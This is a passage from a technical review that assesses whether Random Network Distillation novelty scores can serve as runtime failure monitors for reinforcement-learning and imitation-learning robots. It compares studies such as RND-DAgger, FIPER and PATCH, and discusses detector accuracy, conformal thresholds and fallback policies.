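| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 2,490 | 71.7% | 368 / 708 / 1,214 |

RND-DAgger was clearly ahead only in the maze. In the other two environments, it roughly matched or trailed the best alternative. It needed far fewer takeovers than Ensemble-DAgger in all three environments, but much of that reduction came from its minimal expert time rule. Without the rule, its takeovers in HalfCheetah rose from 708 to 1,985, while the return stayed about the same.

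When Biré and colleagues gave Ensemble-DAgger the same rule, it reached 70.7% of the maze goals, and expert takeovers fell to 77 in RaceCar and 315 in HalfCheetah, both fewer than with RND-DAgger. But the RaceCar count was low because the expert almost never gave control back to the policy. A low takeover count can therefore mean either that the policy rarely needs help or that it rarely gets to act.

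The expert's total working time is a better measure. RND-DAgger took 27.8 minutes in RaceCar, 6.6 in HalfCheetah and 27.0 in the maze. Ensemble-DAgger with the minimal expert time took 30.4, 7.4 and 80.2 minutes, respectively. Ensemble-DAgger needs the expert's action at every step to decide who should be in control, whereas an RND score needs only the state.

This advantage held with a human expert in RaceCar. RND-DAgger did about as well, with a similar number of demonstrations, as a method in which the expert watches the car and chooses when to step in. It took much less of the expert's time, because the game could run at high speed between takeovers without anyone watching.

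False alarms do less harm when an agent is learning with an expert than when it is deployed. Each one takes a few seconds of the expert's time and adds the state to the training data, so the next predictor, unlike a frozen one, will probably treat that state as familiar. The threshold also changes each session because the average score changes with the data. Biré and colleagues measured how well the policies learned and how much help they needed, but did not report an AUROC or false alarm rate for the score itself.

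They also point out that their expert has to take over instantly, which may be impossible or dangerous in a complex real-time setting. They suggest warning the expert in advance, but an RND score rises only once the agent has reached the unfamiliar state. Many deployed systems have no expert on call and would have to stop instead. A robot that stops in front of an unfamiliar obstacle keeps seeing it, so the score may never fall, and a person has to decide when the policy can resume.

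### Comparisons with other detectors

No published study appears to compare RND directly with other detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including RND, but on robots trained by imitation.

The 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues is the broadest recent test on reinforcement learning agents, with 15 detectors, six environments and ten separately trained policies in each environment. Its main comparison covers four faults: sensor noise, missing sensor values, a shifted regime and a stuck actuator. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, averaged over all environments and separately for Humanoid and *Breakout*. Humanoid is a simulated walking body with 45 observed values at each step, and *Breakout* is a simplified version of the game on a 10 × 10 grid.

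| Detector | What it scores | All six environments | Humanoid | *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward transition models | Transition | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.909 |
| Dynamics-model ensemble, prediction error | Transition | 0.917 | 0.981 | 0.805 |
| Dynamics-model ensemble, disagreement | State and action | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.808 |
| Autoencoder | State | 0.861 | 0.939 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.827 | 0.959 | 0.797 |
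| Kernel density | State | 0.715 | 0.666 | 0.693 |

Kernel density ranked third of eight on the simulated lander but 14th of 15 here. The Humanoid results suggest that it ranked lower because it failed to use information in the states, as one would expect with 45 dimensions and limited data. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.959 on the same single states where kernel density scored 0.666, so the states contained enough information to detect most of the anomalies.

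Ensemble disagreement is probably the detector in the table most similar to RND. If the wide-network theory of Zanger and colleagues held for real networks, RND given states and actions would behave like ensemble disagreement, and so would perform much worse than the scores based on transitions.

The choice of faults may even make scores based on single states look more effective than they are. Three of the four faults alter the observations directly. The main comparison leaves out delayed observations, which such scores tend to miss, because the strength of the delay was hard to control in four of the six environments.

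*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* distinguishes rarely visited states from changed environments, which is useful for judging any uncertainty score. One of the five detectors it compares uses dropout uncertainty. On rare states in an unchanged environment, that detector's AUROC was between 0.755 and 0.877 in four simulated tasks. When physical parameters such as gravity or torque changed, its AUROC was between 0.376 and 0.669.

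The paper's own detector, which reconstructs the next state given the current one, scored 0.771 to 0.936 on rare states and 0.696 to 0.860 on changed parameters. The comparison did not include RND. Because RND measures epistemic uncertainty from states, it could show the same drop as dropout.

A direct test would take little work because the lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues has public code and accepts new detectors through a common interface. A fair test would include both a predictor left over from exploration and one fitted afterwards to the final policy's episodes.

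## Unfamiliar states and unsafe states

Premise 4 of the case for reuse is that the states with high novelty scores are those where the policy is likely to fail. Even a detector that flagged every unfamiliar state and nothing else would be a poor safety monitor if the policy coped with most of those states and failed in familiar ones. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can you trust your Agent?* that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and that nobody can establish such a link without further assumptions. The *Breakout* trial did not test for this link, so most of the evidence comes from robots that learned by imitation.

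### Four combinations

A robot can succeed or fail in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The table's nut and towel examples come from Xu and colleagues, and its rope example comes from Römer and colleagues.

| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | It puts a square nut on a peg, as in its training data | The nut slips out of the gripper |
| Unfamiliar scene | It folds a crumpled towel with a blue spatula lying beside it | It lays down a rope that someone has twisted, and the rope springs back |

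A detector that responded only to unfamiliar scenes would miss the slipped nut and raise a false alarm over the spatula. How much these errors matter depends on how common they are. Römer and colleagues report success rates for familiar and altered scenes in three simulated tasks. In Sorting, a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. In Stacking, it places a block in a target area, and in PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped object into position. The altered scenes contain objects of different sizes or shapes, and in Sorting and Stacking the targets also move.

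In the Sorting test, 11 of the 100 familiar episodes and 129 of the 300 altered ones failed. A detector that flagged exactly the 300 altered episodes would catch 129 of the 140 failures but would also flag 171 of the 260 successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, would be 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance. The table gives the same calculation for all three tasks, next to the result for RND.

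| Task | Success rate, familiar | Success rate, altered | Balanced accuracy of a perfect scene detector | Balanced accuracy of RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 89% | 57% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Stacking | 60% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| PushT | 40% | 29% | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Knowing exactly which scenes were altered would therefore predict failure only a little better than chance. The result depends partly on the mix of episodes. With equal numbers of familiar and altered scenes, the figure for Sorting would be 0.70. Failure on PushT would remain hard to predict with any mix, because the policy fails in most familiar scenes too.

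RND did clearly better than the perfect scene detector in Stacking. This is possible because RND scores every step of an episode, while the scene detector uses only the start of the episode. A robot that drops a block in a familiar scene may soon see images unlike those in successful episodes, which can raise the RND score. But the alarm may come only after the mistake.

### Dancing with skulls

Rarity and danger sometimes coincide. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game. They suggest this might be because dangerous states are hard to reach and so are rarer in the agent's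 experience than safe ones.

The character has to time its jump well to get over a skull, and many attempts end in death. If the agent has seen a safe corridor 10,000 times and a successful jump 100 times, a bonus of 1/√N is ten times as high during the jump. A detector using this bonus would give its highest scores where a small mistake is fatal.

However, this was an informal observation, and Burda and colleagues did not test their explanation. The way they calculated returns may also have contributed. After the character died, bonuses from later games still counted towards the agent's return, so dying reduced that return only slightly once the agent had no more points to collect. The argument also applies only to dangers that the agent rarely survives for long or rarely reaches. It fails for states such as the loading ramp, where repeated crashes during training make the danger familiar.

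### Adding the policy's uncertainty

Römer and colleagues designed their system, FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime), to separate harmless novelty from impending failure. It works as follows:

1. The policy's frozen encoder turns the current observation into an embedding, and an RND computes its novelty score.
2. The policy generates a batch of possible action sequences for the same observation, and the code measures how much they disagree.
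3. The code adds up each score over a window of recent steps.
4. The alarm goes off if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step.

Römer and colleagues also tried giving RND the raw images, but the embeddings worked significantly better. This supports their expectation that the policy's encoder filters out some irrelevant detail.

The measure of disagreement is entropy. The code divides the space of possible hand positions into cells and calculates

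H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of the sampled actions that fall in cell c. It does this for each future step in the action sequence and adds the results.

Entropy distinguishes a choice between good options from confusion. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its 32 sampled actions split evenly between one cell on each side. The entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 actions instead land in 32 different neighbouring cells, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance could be larger in the first example because the two sides of the obstacle are far apart, even though the robot has two clear plans.

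The two real tasks were pushing a chair under a table and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The results table gives the balanced accuracy for each.

| Task | RND alone | Action uncertainty alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

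RND alone caught 89% of failures but cleared only 45% of successes. Its correct alarms came after an average of 18% of the maximum episode length, compared with 25% for action uncertainty and 30% for the combination. Early alarms are valuable, but a score that flags most episodes will also flag failures early.

Requiring both signals instead of either one reduced the share of successes falsely flagged from 95% to 35%. A stricter type of threshold made the either-signal version more usable. It caught 93% of failures and left 43% of successes unflagged.

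The averages make the benefit of adding RND look more general than it is. In the three simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test episodes each, adding RND to action uncertainty improved balanced accuracy by at most 0.01. Four fifths of the average improvement comes from the chair task, which had 20 test episodes. About 13 of those were successes, so the drop in the false alarm rate from 40% to 7% amounts to roughly four episodes.

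Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and type of threshold by its average performance on these same five tasks. All the methods had this advantage, so it doesn't necessarily favour FIPER, but any of them could do worse on a new task. They acknowledge that 78% accuracy may be too low for some applications, such as an assembly line where false alarms are costly.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

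Both robot studies set thresholds by conformal prediction. The simplest version is a constant threshold on an episode's highest score, but scores that normally rise and fall during a task call for a threshold that moves with them. Suppose engineers have 38 successful episodes:

1. They use 19 episodes to calculate the average score at each time step.
2. For each of the other 19, they find the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average at any step.
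3. They take the largest of these 19 amounts, say 0.9, and add it to the average at every step.

The resulting threshold stays 0.9 above the normal course of the score. If a new successful episode comes from the same distribution as the other 19, its score has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever crossing the threshold, by the same ranking argument as for a constant threshold. This limit also applies when FIPER requires both signals, because the two signals can't both cross their thresholds more often than either one does.

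The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores could satisfy it, as could one that never raised an alarm. Engineers would need examples of failure to bound the share of failures a detector misses, and these methods are designed to work without such examples.

The guarantee also covers only episodes like those used for calibration. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, a mean target of 5.5%. With the moving conformal threshold, FIPER flagged 16% of successful test episodes. They attribute the excess to the altered scenes in the test, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

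They also used the same episodes to train RND and to set its threshold. The guarantee strictly requires separate episodes, because a predictor usually makes smaller errors on its training data. A threshold based on those errors will be too low for new episodes, even normal ones. Römer and colleagues report that the shortcut worked well, but suggest that separate and larger sets of episodes might bring the false alarm rate closer to its target.

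The number of calibration episodes also limits the guarantee. With the ten episodes used for each real task, the ranking argument can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Nine of the study's ten target rates are lower than that, so the guarantee could hold for only one. Splitting the ten episodes to make a moving threshold leaves even fewer for the ranking.

FIPER's best result came from a type of threshold without any guarantee. It is set separately for each time step so that a chosen share of normal scores exceeds it, which controls false alarms per step but not per episode. Römer and colleagues preferred it because it did best on a measure that rewards early detection, in which an alarm after 30% of the episode earns 0.7 points instead of 1. It scored 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the moving conformal threshold.

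Both thresholds had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, but they would behave very differently in use. The conformal one caught 72% of failures and cleared 84% of successes, while the other caught 91% and cleared 65%. Between 35% and 66% of the episodes in the simulated tests were failures, and a robot that anyone would deploy should fail much less often. Suppose it fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
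|---|---|---|
| Moving conformal threshold | 7.2 | 158 |
| Separate limit at each step | 9.1 | 347 |

Catching each additional failure would mean about 99 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile for a surgical robot but not for one that sorts parcels, because a person has to check every alarm and a misplaced parcel does little harm. Both false alarm counts are probably overestimates for a robot that mostly works in familiar scenes, since the rates come partly from altered scenes.

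### Where RND wins and loses on robots

Xu and colleagues gave RND the robot's observations and planned actions together. In simulation, RND was one of their two best scores, but on real robots it ranked in the top three in 8 of 12 comparisons and never first. The most accurate score, logpZO, ranked first in 7 of the 12. It uses a network trained to transform normal observations into noise with a standard normal distribution, and measures how far the transformed observation lies from zero. Like the density scores, it can fail if the network places an unusual observation no farther from zero than normal ones.

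The two studies disagree about which score gives earlier warnings. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that RND was among the three fastest scores in 3 of 8 settings and logpZO in 7. Römer and colleagues found that RND raised its alarms after 18% of the maximum episode length and logpZO after 35%, with almost the same balanced accuracy (0.67 and 0.69). But their logpZO detector effectively had a much stricter threshold, since it caught 55% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successes. The difference in timing therefore reflects the two alarms' sensitivity more than how early each score responds to a problem.

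Xu and colleagues also tested scenes that changed after calibration. In simulation, they moved the camera up by 10 cm mid-episode, and thresholds from familiar episodes still worked well. On the real robots, they changed the scene from the start, either crumpling the towel and adding the spatula or replacing a white or grey cleaning cloth with a green one. Most of the scores performed worse, and some detectors flagged nearly every episode, although the robots still succeeded in 52% to 76% of them.

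One remedy, recalibrating on successful episodes from each altered scene, improved the results but requires engineers to know about the change and record successes in the new scene before relying on the alarm. Xu and colleagues add that many successes in altered scenes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. Some of the false alarms would then be correct, so the case for premise 4 depends partly on the definition of success.

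The trained scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score may detect a dropped object quickly but miss a hazard that is visible only in the images.

A more recent comparison tests whether monitors can ignore harmless changes. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, recorded 400 short windows of two real robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack. The windows fall equally into four groups:

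- normal operation
- clutter that stays outside the robot's path
- a hand or towel that briefly enters the work area
- an obstacle that stays in the robot's path

Only the lasting obstacle should trigger an alarm. An RND that scored actions in context rarely raised false alarms, but it missed many lasting obstacles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that signals of confidence in the actions can remain stable even when something blocks the planned movement. A monitor modelled on FIPER was the best of the single-score methods, but it still raised too many alarms over brief obstructions.

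Römer and colleagues had found the same weakness in an action-based RND, which caught only 43% of failures while correctly passing 80% of successes. Their observation-based RND had the opposite problem, flagging too many successes as failures. Xu and colleagues' version, which used both inputs, balanced the two kinds of error better than logpZO did in simulation. The choice of input seems to affect which mistakes RND makes, although the three studies also used different policies, tasks and thresholds.

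Zhou and colleagues' own monitor, PATCH, uses the planned actions to identify the part of the image the robot is about to move through. It predicts how that part should look, discounts changes caused by the robot's own movement, and raises an alarm if an unexplained difference persists. When an obstacle appears, the monitor stores the predicted view in its memory instead of the observed one, so it does not gradually come to treat the obstacle as normal. PATCH had the best balanced accuracy in the comparison.

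Unlike a plain novelty score, this approach measures relevance to the robot's next movement. But the test counted an alarm as correct if the obstacle called for intervention, without checking whether the robot would otherwise have failed. The test also focused on visible objects near the robot, so it provides no evidence about failures with other causes, such as a worn motor.

### Whether an alarm makes the agent safer

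The robot studies count failed tasks, which is different from measuring harm. A robot can fail to stack a block without hurting anyone, or knock someone over and still deliver its parcel. Haider and colleagues define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, where risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. By this standard, a self-driving car may slow down in an unknown situation, even though this makes it worse at its task, but it must never crash.

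Haider and colleagues compared several out-of-distribution detectors on reinforcement learning agents and found it difficult in practice to tell harmless novelty from potentially unsafe novelty. They also found that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how the evaluators define an unknown situation.

Suppose an environment changes in 1,000 episodes and the change makes 100 of them unsafe. A detector that flags 900 of these episodes, including 80 of the unsafe ones, detects 90% of the changed episodes. However, it misses a fifth of the unsafe episodes, and 820 of its 900 alarms are unnecessary for preventing harm.

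One proposal is for developers to specify the conditions in which the agent will operate and study how unknown events could appear there before choosing a detector, a threshold and a fallback policy, which takes control after an alarm. In some applications the fallback can do nothing, but a drone in flight would fall if its fallback did nothing.

The fallback also carries risks. Suppose a car's policy would cause an accident in 1% of flagged situations, and an emergency stop would cause one in 2%. If the accidents are equally severe, stopping at every alarm doubles the expected damage in those situations, even if the detector identifies unfamiliar situations perfectly. If accidents after a stop do only a tenth as much damage, stopping cuts the expected damage by 80%.
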